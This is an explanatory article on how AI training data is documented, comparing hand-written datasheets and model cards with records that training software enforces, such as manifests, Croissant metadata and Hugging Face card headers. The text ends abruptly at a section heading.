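# Passive and active documentation of AI training data

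## What passive and active records of training data are

Training data documentation records where the data used to train a machine-learning model came from, how much of it there is, what the developer removed, and who gave permission for its use. Customers, regulators and auditors depend on these records because they can rarely inspect the data itself, which many developers keep private.

People write most records of training data by hand. If the data changes and nobody edits the record, the record becomes wrong, but training continues. Database engineers had the same problem in the 1970s and came to distinguish passive descriptions, which only people read and update, from active ones, which other software has to use. Researchers still disagree about whether the documents that accompany AI datasets and models can be made active in that sense, and whether an auditor could then rely on them.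 Some defend documents written by people. Others want training software that reads the record and stops when it does not match the data, signatures that outsiders can check, or laws that require developers to keep records current.

### Dictionaries, datasheets and model cards

Metadata is data that describes other data, such as its source, size, format, licence and meaning. A data dictionary is an organised store of metadata for one organisation or database. The *Prospectus for Data Dictionary System Standard* (1980), from the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), reproduces a typical entry, for an item named CUSTOMER-NUMBER. The entry specifies the format (a letter and six digits), gives the short name that assembly-language programs use for the item, and records that the number identifies a customer account and originates in the sales department. The customer numbers themselves are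 stored separately, in a database or on tape.

The nearest thing in machine learning is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish a sheet of operating characteristics and test results with each component. Their version is a document in which the creators of a dataset answer questions in seven groups:

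- Motivation: why the creators made the dataset, who they were and who funded them.
- Composition: what each item is, how many there are, what errors or sensitive material they contain, and whether the dataset relies on outside resources, such as websites, that may change.
- Collection process: how and when the creators gathered the data, whom they paid to do it, and whether the people in the data knew and consented.
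- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the creators did to the raw data, and whether they kept a copy of it.
- Uses: what the dataset has served for so far, and what nobody should use it for.
- Distribution: who receives the dataset, when, and under what licence.
- Maintenance: who looks after it, how often it will change, and what happens to older versions.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still treats these seven groups as the existing standard. Gebru and colleagues filled in a sample sheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs for face recognition research. According to the sheet, the collection was created to study recognition where nobody controls pose, lighting or clothing, and specifically to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Purpose and consent are asserted facts, meaning that software cannot compute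 them from files or logs and a person has to state them.

A datasheet is a passive record by design. Gebru and colleagues did not want anyone to automate the writing, because they meant it to make creators reflect. They also ruled out using a datasheet to track versions or as "verification or proof" of what a dataset contains, two uses an auditor might hope for.

A model card describes the trained model instead. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages in nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as demographic groups or lighting conditions), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Most of the card covers how well the model performs for different groups of people. It also has a field for the model's version and how it differs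 from earlier ones. The template requires much less detail about training data. According to the paper, this information "may not be possible to provide in practice", in which case the card should give minimal details, such as the distribution of various factors in the data.

A model card identifies a model but may reveal little about its data, while a datasheet describes a dataset in detail without necessarily naming any model trained on it. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that developers publish the two together. This helps readers, but it does not show that the developer used exactly the files the datasheet describes.

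### The definitions of 1980

The National Bureau of Standards defined passive and active dictionaries in nearly the same words in the prospectus and in its *Guideline for Planning and Using a Data Dictionary System* (1980), issued a month earlier. Only people use a passive dictionary, to enter or look up descriptions of data. The programs that process the data contain their own descriptions of it, so each fact is recorded in at least two places, and changing one does not change the other. An active dictionary is "the ONLY source" (the capitals are the Bureau's) of data descriptions for compilers, which turn source code into something a computer can run, and for database management systems and other such software.

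The Bureau's example was COBOL, a programming language for business. Every COBOL program has a section called the DATA DIVISION, which declares the records and fields the program will handle. With a passive dictionary, a programmer types that section, whereas the software of an active dictionary generates it from the stored entries, merges it with the rest of the source code and passes the whole to the compiler. If the customer number grows by one digit, somebody edits one dictionary entry and each program picks up the new length the next time it is compiled, so nobody has to remember to update a second copy.

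The Bureau calls such a dictionary "active with respect to the COBOL compiler". The same dictionary may be passive with respect to every other program, and even for the compiler, part of an entry may be passive. Compilation depends on the length and format of CUSTOMER-NUMBER but not on the note about the sales department, which could be false for years and every program would still run. A record is therefore active for a particular fact and a particular program, and it is more or less active overall depending on how many such pairs it covers.

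The National Bureau of Standards warned that a dictionary cannot automatically tell apart two items that have the same name but different meanings, so people had to do it. Its example was "rank", which might be a military rank or a position in a series.

The definition also has a weakness, because a dictionary becomes the only source "through software interfaces and computer operating procedures", and staff can ignore procedures. A programmer who types a DATA DIVISION by hand, for example, bypasses the dictionary. The guideline says that an active dictionary "enforces" data standards, while the prospectus says it only assists in enforcing them, which seems the safer wording. Most stand-alone dictionary packages of the time were active only when a user chose to invoke the feature. The National Bureau of Standards planned to require only a passive capability in its federal standard, with further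 functions as optional modules. For a 1981 report, its staff went on to interview agencies about their needs.

### Two meanings of "active"

Current database tutorials often use "active" differently. GeeksforGeeks' *Difference between Active and Passive Data Dictionary* defines an active dictionary as one that the database system maintains automatically. IncludeHelp's *data dictionary in dbms* describes one that the system updates at every access. Both definitions reverse the 1980 usage, in which the description drove the system. phoenixNAP's *What Is an Active Data Dictionary?* combines both meanings, listing real-time updates and the enforcement of constraints as benefits.

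The confusion does little harm inside a database. The database system looks up the structure of its tables in its own dictionary to answer queries, so the description can hardly differ from the actual structure. The confusion matters more for training data, which usually sits as ordinary files in storage. Those files can change regardless of what anyone has written about them.

Suppose an engineer copies 300,000 scraped web pages into a training folder without checking their licences. With a passive record, the system updates the document count within minutes, so the record is accurate, but the next training run includes the pages. With an active record, the training job loads only the files listed in it, so the pages stay out until somebody adds them to the list and fills in the required fields. Both records may end up accurate, but only the active one requires a person to decide whether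 to include the data before it reaches the model. An active record takes more work to run, and a mistake in it will hold up legitimate work.

The tutorials also define "passive" inconsistently. According to Dataedo's *What is Passive Data Dictionary (and what are the benefits)*, people update a passive dictionary manually "or with dedicated software". A record that a script regenerates every night is passive by that definition and close to active by IncludeHelp's. By the Bureau's test it is passive, because no other program depends on it. The Bureau's definition is stricter and worth keeping for audit, since automatic updating already has its own plain name.

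### Drift

Drift is the growing difference between a record and the data it describes. Gebru and colleagues anticipated drift in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They asked for an updated datasheet with each updated version of a dataset, and conceded that data that changes very often would probably need different questions and a different workflow. In practice, the documentation of public datasets contains little about what happens after publication, according to *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025).

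The familiar form of drift is lag, where the data changes but the record isn't updated. Automatic updating solves this, but it doesn't correct a mismatch between the record and the snapshot, the exact, fixed version of a dataset that one training run used.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset in March, then deletes 20,000 documents from the dataset in April after a complaint. Software updates the record the same day. An auditor who opens the record in June finds an accurate description of the current data, but no sign of the 20,000 documents the model also learned from. A neglected record, last edited in March, would have served the auditor better. Deleting a file does not alter a model that has already learned from it, so anyone investigating the model needs the record that matches the snapshot it was trained on, however old. The Bureau had no reason to dwell on this because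 its dictionaries served programs that were about to process the data as it then stood, whereas an audit of a model concerns past training.

Google's model cards for Gemini show how such a gap opens. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card from September, does not describe the training data and refers the reader to *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August. That card refers to *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from July, which refers to the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), from May, which refers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025). The Gemini 3 Flash card refers in turn to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which has two paragraphs listing broad categories of data (web documents, code, images, audio and video) and sources (crawled, licensed, user and synthetic data). The Gemini 3 Flash card introduces its reference as information about "Gemini 3 Pro Image", a different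 model, which looks like a hand-editing mistake.

The main difficulty is the dates. A knowledge cutoff is roughly the point at which a model's information about the world ends. Google DeepMind gives a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro and March 2026 for 3.6 Flash. For 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, it gives March 2026 in some domains and January 2025 in others. The index of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the Gemini 3 Pro card as last updated on 18 November 2025, so the only description in the chain is months older than some of the newer models' data. Its categories are so broad that they may well cover the later data too, but a reader cannot tell what was added, or when.

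Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2 July 2026) has a related gap. It is a single record for "the Gemini 3 Pro family", under which it includes 3.5 Flash and at least six other models. It gives the January 2025 cutoff and adds that Google may periodically update models after that date. Even if everything in it is true, an auditor can't tell from it which statements apply to which model.

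### What an auditor asks, and five grades of record

The National Bureau of Standards told managers to aim for dictionary content that is "consistent, current, and accurate", and it expected this to take staff time even with good software. An auditor of an AI model has slightly different requirements. The record must be complete, with every source and every required fact present. It must also be accurate, kept current as the data changes, and linked to a particular model, so that the auditor can tell which snapshot went into that model. A record can meet some of these requirements and fail others. The Gemini 3 Pro card, for example, may be accurate about Gemini 3 Pro, but it doesn't cover what Google added for 3.8 Flash.

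How much an auditor can accept without checking depends on how the record was made and what happens when it is wrong. Records fall into five grades. The table shows what happens to one recorded fact, a count of 1,200,000 documents, when someone deletes 50,000 of them before training and tells no one.

| Grade | Where the count comes from | What follows the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | A person types it | The old count stays until someone edits it |
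| Generated by software | A script counts the files | The new count appears at the next run, and nobody need notice |
| Checked against the data | A person or a script enters it, and software later compares it with the files | Software reports the mismatch, but training can go ahead |
| Enforced | The training job takes its list of files from the record | The job stops until someone restores the files or changes the record |
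| Attested | A signed statement ties the record to one training run | An outsider can check which list of files that run used |

Only an enforced record is necessarily active in the 1980 sense. The Bureau already described dictionaries that produced documentation as a by-product of development, which roughly matches the generated grade, and others that helped validate data, which roughly matches the checked grade. Attestation, which is newer, is a signed statement, often produced by secure hardware, that a given computation ran on given inputs.

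A document count alone is a weak check, because someone could swap 50,000 documents for 50,000 others without changing the total. The stronger grades therefore tend to rely on a content hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. A manifest is a machine-readable list of the files in a snapshot, with a hash and the required facts for each. If the developer keeps the manifest from each training run and links it to the resulting model, later edits to the dataset won't change the record of what that run used.

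The grades apply to single facts, and one document usually contains facts of different grades. In the same manifest, the hashes may be enforced while the licence field was filled in once by an employee and hasn't been looked at since. A training job can stop when that field is blank, but it can't verify that the licence is real.

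## The case for documentation written by people

Those who defend hand-written documentation think the work of filling in a record, such as looking up a licence, is valuable in itself. A person who has to write down where data came from may discover that nobody on the team knows, while the team can still find out or drop the data. Filling in the same field with a script would not lead to this discovery, so on this view automating a datasheet would remove much of the reason for having one.

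Gebru and colleagues add that writing documentation by hand gives creators a chance to change what they are doing. This depends on timing, so they ask creators to read every question before collecting data, then answer each group of questions at the matching stage of the work. One question is whether people who consented can later withdraw. A team that reads it before recruiting anyone can still build a way to withdraw, but a week before release it is probably too late to add one.

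They also worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers. When they tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones if these were grouped in one section, so the final version spreads them across the stages of the work. They conceded that datasheets will always take time, may expose an organisation to legal risk, and will probably only get written where they fit into a team's existing routine. They did not compare teams that wrote a datasheet with teams that didn't, so they argue for the value of reflection without testing it, and the evidence has to come from other work.

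### What happened when teams wrote the documents

The closest thing to evidence about the people who write documentation comes from Google. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes how two years of work with 12 teams there produced 22 cards. A Data Card is a structured summary of a dataset that includes the reasons behind it as well as its contents.

One team noticed that some models inferred a person's gender from their name, and that earlier training sets contained too few names from outside America and the English-speaking world. It built a more varied set of biographies from Wikipedia, then spent about 20 hours writing a card for it. Writing the card forced the team to rethink some design decisions, which made the project take longer. Experts who discussed the card with the team pointed out that gender is hard to establish from a biography. The team settled on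 "perceived gender", judged from gendered words in the text, and used the card to explain why the dataset leaves out non-binary people.

Another team had labelled 100,000 boxes in 30,000 images with each person's perceived gender and age range. Its card reported that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and the company's internal reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable. The share turned out to be fairly typical for this kind of data, and 30% of the boxes covered less than 1% of the image, too small an area to judge anyone's age. The team added a section on box sizes to the card. A script could have counted the unknown labels, but the explanation emerged only because somebody asked about the number.

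Both accounts come from people who designed the cards and helped write them, and Pushkarna and colleagues call their evidence qualitative and anecdotal. Both teams started their card after finishing the dataset, which made the documentation feel like extra work. The biography team found that some of the discussion about its card was really about the dataset and would have been useful at the design stage. Still, the team revised its decisions because it had to write them down, as Gebru and colleagues had hoped a team would.

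### Reasons that are not in the data

The cards also show which parts of a record need a person. Pushkarna and colleagues split each topic into questions at three levels of detail. For sensitive personal attributes, such as religion or disability, the broadest question is whether the dataset contains any. A more detailed one is whether the team collected them on purpose or whether someone could infer them from other data. The most detailed one is why the dataset includes them and how that might affect its use.

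Teams found the broad questions easiest to answer and the questions about reasons hardest, because people often hadn't put their reasons into words. The reasons were also what helped readers assess risk, and analyzing the files can't recover them. A log can show that an engineer removed 50,000 documents on a certain day, but unless the engineer wrote down why, a reader can't tell whether the aim was to protect privacy or to save space.

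Pushkarna and colleagues at Google recommend automating statistics, such as counts, and other reproducible results wherever software is more accurate than a person. The teams writing the cards often asked for this. Readers objected only to automating certain fields, especially those that contain assumptions or reasons.

Writing cards by hand didn't guarantee that teams thought about their answers either. Teams often started from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template, and ended up with answers that were identical and wrong. Any error in the original spread to the copies. Some teams deleted questions that did not seem to apply, and some wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. For auditors, this is a serious problem with the reflection argument, because a copied card can look as complete as one that a team argued over for 20 hours.

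Google's first remedy was to give each new card two reviewers who did not know the dataset, but their comments were often too speculative to act on. Reviewers did better when they used a form to rate the card on five qualities, such as accountability and usefulness, and gave evidence for each rating. This helps, but it requires more human labour, which was already in short supply.

### What a datasheet does for its readers

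A datasheet might also make its readers think. Boyd tested this on 23 machine-learning engineers in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), and also published the experiment as a journal article in 2021.

Each engineer received a fictional brief from a national jewellery chain. The chain wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, then to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. The brief came with 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had selected so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also got a datasheet that described the imbalance and stated that the people in the photographs had not necessarily agreed to their publication.

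The engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned how to use the data. Boyd then interviewed them, beginning with general questions about their plan and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each engineer first raised an ethical issue.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet (11) | Without datasheet (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
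| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Seven of 11 against four of 12 is encouraging but weak evidence. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five (by Fisher's exact test). The engineers' use of the datasheet is more informative. Ten of the 11 opened it without encouragement, and four raised their first issue while reading it. One had been joking that most of it was irrelevant, then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. No one had, and the engineer began to feel uncomfortable about using the photographs.

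All 12 engineers without a datasheet also named an issue by the end of the interview, so they evidently had the knowledge but needed a reason to bring it up. Boyd concluded that just asking engineers about ethical problems might help a lot, preferably at irregular intervals, since they could soon start answering "no" out of habit if the question were on a routine form.

The timing probably helped both groups. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about race and policing. Boyd also wrote the datasheet, and made it candid about the skew in the photographs. A company has less reason to be so candid about its own data. Most importantly, the experiment tested the effect of reading a datasheet, so it can't support the claim that writing one makes the writer reflect.

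### Who writes the documents, and with what time

In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil society organisation, reviewed 37 proposed forms of AI documentation and 22 empirical studies. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with any empirical evidence about their use. They found several plausible ways documentation could improve how organisations govern AI, including informing later users and prompting ethical discussion, but limited evidence directly linking it to better outcomes. They chose their studies for relevance and did not search exhaustively.

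The studies of practitioners in their review help explain why the evidence is thin. Organisations rarely make documentation a priority unless a regulator or client demands it. Staff believe it counts for less in evaluations and promotions than product work, and the people who write a document often don't benefit from it. When time runs short, writers reuse text about other systems, leave questions blank, or record only what their own team needs. Those who leave the writing until the end have often forgotten the details.

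People who reflect on a dataset also need the authority to change it. Winecoff and Bogen describe an ethnographic study of an organisation whose staff recognised, while discussing how to label data, that identity is complicated. Datasheets are supposed to prompt this kind of thinking. But the organisation still recorded race as mutually exclusive categories, because business demands largely determined what it documented and how.

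Practitioners in these studies often wanted to automate as much documentation as possible, though some accepted that parts of it had to stay manual. Winecoff and Bogen point out that the reasons behind design decisions are hard to document automatically and often crucial for judging harm, so in an organisation that neglects documentation, the most important parts may be the first to go out of date.

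### Replies to the problem of upkeep

Letting more people update hand-written records is one answer to the usual objection that people don't keep them current. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei et al., 2021) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, designed its data cards as "living documents". The cards are on GitHub, a site for shared code, where anyone can propose an addition or correction, so unlike a published paper, they can change after release. Unanswered sections carry the placeholder "More Information Needed" to encourage people to fill them in.

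McMillan-Major and colleagues also wrote cards for GEM, a benchmark for systems that generate text. The organisers of a benchmark may clean a dataset, add to it or change its format, so the original documentation no longer describes it accurately. GEM's cards therefore have a section for recording changes to the original dataset, which addresses one common source of drift as it arises.

The placeholder is useful to an auditor because it makes a gap visible. Nothing similar marks an outdated sentence, so a living card still depends on somebody noticing the change and editing the text. That person may not know what to write. McMillan-Major and colleagues acknowledge that the people who add a dataset to Hugging Face's library are not always those who made it. An open invitation to write documentation has not been enough either. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey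 and colleagues, 2023) examined model cards on the same site and found that most developers had not followed its instructions. Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the cards for the developers.

Bhat and colleagues concluded that encouragement has to come while people are building the model. Their tool, DocML, works inside JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code in short blocks, or cells, with notes in between. It does two things:

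- It nudges. A panel beside the code lists the sections of a model card, with a short description of each and links to good examples. If the author tries to export a card with empty sections, DocML points them out first.
- It links text to code. DocML recognises common programming libraries and uses them to guess which cells clean the data, train the model and so on. The author can correct the guesses, then jump from a section of the card to the code it describes.

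DocML also keeps the text of the card in the same file as the code, which avoids the problem of writing one fact down in two places.

Bhat and colleagues tested DocML with 16 people, half of whom used the tool and half of whom did not. All had already heard of model cards. They received a half-finished project and a poor model card that didn't match the code in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose a model and improve its card, and about another 20 to build a new model and update the documentation.

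Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, while none of the eight without it did. The tool also saved people from searching through the code, and most of its users kept their notes and model card consistent. Six of the people without it mostly corrected the card and left the old statement in the notes.

The tool made no visible difference to accuracy, though. The group with DocML fixed nine of its 24 planted errors (three for each of eight people), and the group without it fixed ten. Because of a technical fault, one person in the DocML group got the tool only at the end of the second task. That person was one of the three who wrote about ethics, and fixed two errors, while the seven who had the tool throughout fixed one each.

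The test was short and used an unfamiliar tool, and Bhat and colleagues accept that it could not show long-term effects, although they mention a benefit to "long-term documentation quality" in their abstract. The result makes sense because, although DocML's links show an author where to look, the author still has to read the code, compare it with the text and notice any mismatch. A card with these links is easier to maintain than an ordinary one, but it is just as passive.

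### What survives if software fills in the facts

The case for human writing would be nearly as strong if software took over the counts, formats, dates and file lists. People are worse than software at filling in those fields, and copying a number into a form prompts little reflection. The team with the unknown age labels learned from having to explain the 40%, and it would have learned the same if a script had produced the figure. Readers might not lose much either. About half of the issues that engineers raised while reading Boyd's datasheet arose from technical passages, such as the one on how the images were selected, and software could generate some of that text from collection logs.

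A person would still need to document the data's purpose, consent, known limits and the reasons for including or removing data. A person would also need to decide whether to change course, which requires facing the questions early and having the power to act on the answers. There is little evidence that writing documentation leads people to change course, and it comes mainly from two accounts by Google and three people in a small laboratory study. But the claim is plausible, and 20 hours is little time to spend on a dataset that many models may use.

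Partial automation has its own risk, because new figures can make old explanations look current. Suppose the team with the age labels later replaced its smallest images and the share of unknown labels fell to 10%. Software would update the figure at once, but the paragraph beside it would still explain why so many labels were unknown. A reader would notice that mismatch, but not one in which the old explanation still sounded reasonable. It would be sensible to put a name and date on each written answer, keep it with the snapshot it describes, and ask the writer to confirm or revise it when the figures it relies on change.

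An auditor could then use the written answers as evidence of what the developer claimed to know and intend at the time, but even a thoughtful answer about consent would not prove that anyone had consented.

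## The case for records that the training system reads and enforces

Hand-written records stay accurate only if somebody remembers to edit them. The alternative is to make training depend on the record, as compiling a COBOL program depended on an active dictionary. An engineer who changes the data but forgets to update the record then learns of the mistake quickly, because the next training run won't start. In an ordinary datasheet, the same mistake remains until a reader notices it, perhaps an auditor a year later, when the people who could correct it may have left.

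This argument is compatible with most of the case for having people write the documentation. Software can require someone to answer a question about consent before the data goes in, without supplying the answer. It also gives people a reason to make time for documentation that they otherwise lack, because a training job that won't start without it creates the kind of demand that usually comes only from a regulator or client.

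### How an enforced record works

A development team can build such a record in six steps:

1. Declare a schema, which is a list of the fields each batch of documents must have and the values each field accepts. A batch of web pages might need a source, a collection date, a language, a licence from a fixed list, and the name of the employee who approved it.
2. Check new data on entry. Software compares each batch with the schema before the batch joins the corpus, and sets it aside if a required field is blank or contains a value that isn't allowed.
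3. Hash every file. Software computes a content hash for each accepted file and writes it into the manifest, next to the file's name and required fields.
4. Record each processing step. A script that removes duplicates, for example, stores the hashes of the files it read, its own version and settings, and the hashes of the files it wrote. Together these entries form the lineage.
5. Compare before training. The training job opens the manifest, recomputes the hash of every file it is about to load, and stops if a file is missing or its hash differs.
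6. Produce the documents. Software fills in the datasheet, and the data section of the model card, from the manifest that the run used. It copies in the answers people wrote, with their names and dates.

The sixth step generates the datasheet from the records, as an active dictionary generated the DATA DIVISION for a COBOL program, so nobody has to maintain a second copy of the document count.

SHA-256, a common choice of hash, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which software usually writes as 64 characters. The manifest is also a file, so the team can hash it too:

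- hᵢ = SHA-256(fileᵢ), for each file i
- M = the list of all entries (nameᵢ, hᵢ, fieldsᵢ)
- s = SHA-256(M)

Any change to a file changes its hash h, which changes the manifest M and therefore s, the value computed from M. If the developer stores s with the finished model, an auditor who later receives a manifest can check whether it is the one used to compute s.

One file often contains thousands of documents, so a changed file hash shows that something in the file is different, but not which document. If people are going to ask whether a model learned from their web page, the manifest needs an entry for each document. The hashes for a million documents take up about 32 megabytes, which is little compared with the documents themselves.

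The team also has to choose how the fifth step works. The job can check everything in the training folder against the manifest, or it can load only the files the manifest lists. If an engineer has copied unlicensed pages into the folder, the job stops and reports them under the first design and trains without them under the second. The second is closer to the 1980 definition of an active dictionary, because under the first, the folder's contents determine what the model learns from, and the manifest matters only if somebody runs the comparison.

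### One corpus and three records

For a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, a team might keep a hand-written card and a catalogue that updates automatically, and save a manifest when it trains a model.

| Event | Documents in the corpus | Hand-kept card | Live catalogue | Manifest of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team writes the card | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | none yet |
| It removes 30,000 documents | 970,000 | 1,000,000 | 970,000 | none yet |
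| It adds 120,000 | 1,090,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,090,000 | none yet |
| It trains the model | 1,090,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,090,000 | 1,090,000 |
| It removes another 50,000 | 1,040,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,040,000 | 1,090,000 |

An auditor who asks after the last event what the model was trained on gets three different answers. The card's count is too low by only 90,000, but the card is wrong about 150,000 documents, because it covers 30,000 that the model was not trained on and omits 120,000 that it was.

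The catalogue correctly counts the documents now in the corpus, but it omits 50,000 that the model was trained on. Although its count is closer than the card's, the developer chose to delete those 50,000 documents after training, and an auditor may well want to know about them. A catalogue that kept its old versions would work nearly as well as the manifest if someone had recorded which version the training run loaded.

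The manifest correctly counts what the run could load. A run may still stop early, repeat some documents or draw more heavily on some sources than others, so the team should save the settings that control this alongside the manifest.

Suppose that 80,000 of the original documents, none of which were later removed, came from a website that forbids commercial use. The employee who registered them entered the licence as CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use. The card, the catalogue and the manifest all repeat the mistake. The enforced system doesn't catch it, because the field is filled in, the value is on the permitted list and the hashes match. The system then prints the wrong licence in the datasheet it generates, where readers may trust it more than they would in a document somebody had typed.

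Once somebody notices the mistake, the team can use the manifest to find the files that carry the wrong entry, trace every file made from them, and list the models trained on any of these files. With only the card, the team would know that there was a licensing problem somewhere in a million documents, but not which documents were affected.

### Croissant

Croissant, a metadata format for machine-learning datasets, is maintained by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and is an attempt to provide a common language for such records. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, describe its four layers:

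- The dataset layer gives general facts, such as the name, licence and version.
- The resource layer lists the files and where to find them.
- The structure layer explains how to turn the files into records with named fields, such as an image and the date somebody took it.
- The semantic layer explains what those records are for, including which ones belong to the training set and which field contains the label a model should learn to predict.

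A Croissant file describes the data without containing it and can be added without changing the data, which made the format easy for large repositories to adopt. Akhtar and colleagues counted over 400,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions across Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, and MLCommons (2026) puts the total at 700,000.

Loaders can work directly from these files. In an example by Akhtar and colleagues, a few lines of code pass the web address of a Croissant file to TensorFlow Datasets, a library for preparing training data. The library downloads the listed files and writes them to disk in a form that common training frameworks can read. If a user wants only the validation images from COCO, a well-known collection of photographs, the loader can use the Croissant file to fetch only the archive it needs. A wrong column name would probably break the loading. With such a loader, Croissant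 is therefore active for file locations, structure and data types, and reaches the enforced grade for those fields.

Croissant is much weaker at verifying that the files are the right ones. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) says that a description "may" include a SHA-256 hash for each file. It strongly recommends hashes for datasets with version numbers, and warns that a loader may raise an error if somebody changes a file without updating its hash. The hash can also be entered incorrectly. In the specification's opening example, the value labelled "sha256" is 32 characters long, half the length of a real SHA-256 hash, so a loader that compared it with the file's actual hash would reject the file.

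MLCommons's rules for live datasets, whose contents keep changing, create a problem for audits. They recommend leaving out the hash of any file that is likely to change, and keeping the same version number when an update only adds newer data. The example MLCommons gives is a collection of stock prices with one file per year. The current year's file grows every day and has no hash, so models trained in March and November could use different data under the same version number. MLCommons also describes a layout that is better for audits, with a separate file for each day that isn't changed once written. Every file can then have a hash, but the developer still has to save the list of files each training run used.

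The licence field is compulsory, but a loader does not use it to read files, so a false entry causes no error. For loading, the field is as passive as a sentence in a datasheet. So are the fields in Croissant's extension for responsible AI, which turns questions from datasheets and Data Cards into named fields. Software can find a dataset's stated limitations more easily in these fields than in prose, but no loader depends on them.

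### Croissant as an "active enforcer"

Version 1.1 of Croissant, published in January 2026, added ways to record lineage and conditions of use. For example, a description can now record that ImageNet-C is a deliberately corrupted version of the image collection ImageNet, and name the process that produced it. It can record the same details for a single file or column, as well as who labelled each image. This gives step four of an enforced system a standard place to store its results. Someone still has to write the entries or set up software to do it, and the data will load even if the entries are missing.

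Croissant expresses conditions of use as standard codes, such as one for "General Research Use". MLCommons argues that software agents can use these codes to check whether a proposed use is allowed, which would make Croissant "an active enforcer of data governance within automated workflows".

A developer could use the format to build a training job that reads the conditions, compares them with its own declared purpose and stops if the two conflict. But the format itself can't stop a run, and the declared purpose would also be an unverified claim. A company that labelled a commercial run as research would pass the check.

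The codes can also be wrong. One example policy in the *Croissant Format Specification* is described as allowing general research for non-commercial purposes, but its code permits "Health or Medical or Biomedical Use". A person who read the description would allow a non-commercial study of traffic, while a program that enforced the code would reject it. This is presumably a small editing mistake, but it appears in the official guide, and the program could not detect it.

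The figure of 700,000 datasets does not measure how often anyone uses Croissant as an active record. Repositories can generate the Croissant file from information they already hold, such as a dataset card, and separate tools such as *Croissant Baker* (2026) generate it from the data files. Someone who then loads the dataset through the repository's own software may never open the Croissant file, in which case the record has reached only the generated grade. The user study by Akhtar and colleagues tested how people write the metadata, not whether training jobs comply with it. Its nine volunteers, all from Croissant's own development community, were asked to describe ten datasets.

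### The Hugging Face card header

Part of each Hugging Face dataset card can control how software loads the data, though the cards are better known as pages for people to read. The card is a text file that may begin with a header in YAML, a simple format for settings. One short header lists two groups of examples, called splits, with 1,000 examples for training and 50 for validation. It also gives each split's size in bytes and the paths to its files.

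Hugging Face's *Manual Configuration* explains that authors can use the header to assign files to splits, and the company's loading library follows those instructions. According to Hugging Face's *Build and load*, the library also compares what it has loaded with the figures in the record and raises an error if they don't match. By contrast, Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* tells authors to enter the licence themselves, and the website uses it to display the terms and help people filter their searches.

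| Field in the header | What the loading library does with it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| File paths for each split | Loads the files that match | Enforced, unless the user names other files |
| Number of examples | Stops if the loaded data has a different number | Enforced by default, but the user can switch it off |
| Licence | Nothing that affects loading | Written by hand |

Two users ran into the check on the number of examples. One of them, in the GitHub bug report *NonMatchingSplitsSizesError*, tried to load a collection of Spanish tweets whose record listed 597,433,111 examples. The library found 24,898,932, about 4% of that, and stopped. The dataset has "small" in its name, so the recorded figure may have come from a larger version, and the user thought they had updated the data at some point. The user reported that an older version of the library had loaded the same dataset without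 complaint, so what the check catches can depend on the library's version.

The other mismatch was much smaller. In *Error when generating train split*, yzhanglp reported that a dataset had 34,900,700 examples when it should have had 34,960,700. A person reading the card would hardly have noticed a difference of less than 0.2%, and in a live catalogue the new number would have replaced the old one. Someone replied on the discussion page that a later change should have fixed the problem.

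In both cases the library did what an active record should do, but the user can turn the check off by adding the setting "no_checks" to the loading command. Hugging Face documents this option, which is reasonable for a public library, since a researcher shouldn't have to wait for someone else to correct a number. The header alone is therefore weak evidence for an auditor, who would also need to see the code that loaded the data.

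The default check is also quite shallow, since replacing documents with the same number of others doesn't change the count. The library can compare SHA-256 hashes too, but only if the user asks. Hugging Face's *Builder classes* explains that the default mode skips all checks on the downloaded files so that datasets load faster the first time. *Build and load*, however, describes only the hash comparison as off by default.

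The short header above gives the training files as "data/train-*", where the asterisk stands for any ending, so a new file called "train-extra" would become part of the training set without anyone editing the header. The count would reveal the addition, if the header has one and the check is on. Croissant allows similar patterns. A manifest meant for audit should name every file, even though patterns save authors a lot of typing.

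The header is also optional. If a repository contains only data files, the library uses their file extensions to determine how to load them. A COBOL program could not compile without its descriptions of the data. On Hugging Face, an author who writes no header avoids the risk of a mismatch, and so benefits from documenting less.

### Google's earlier tools

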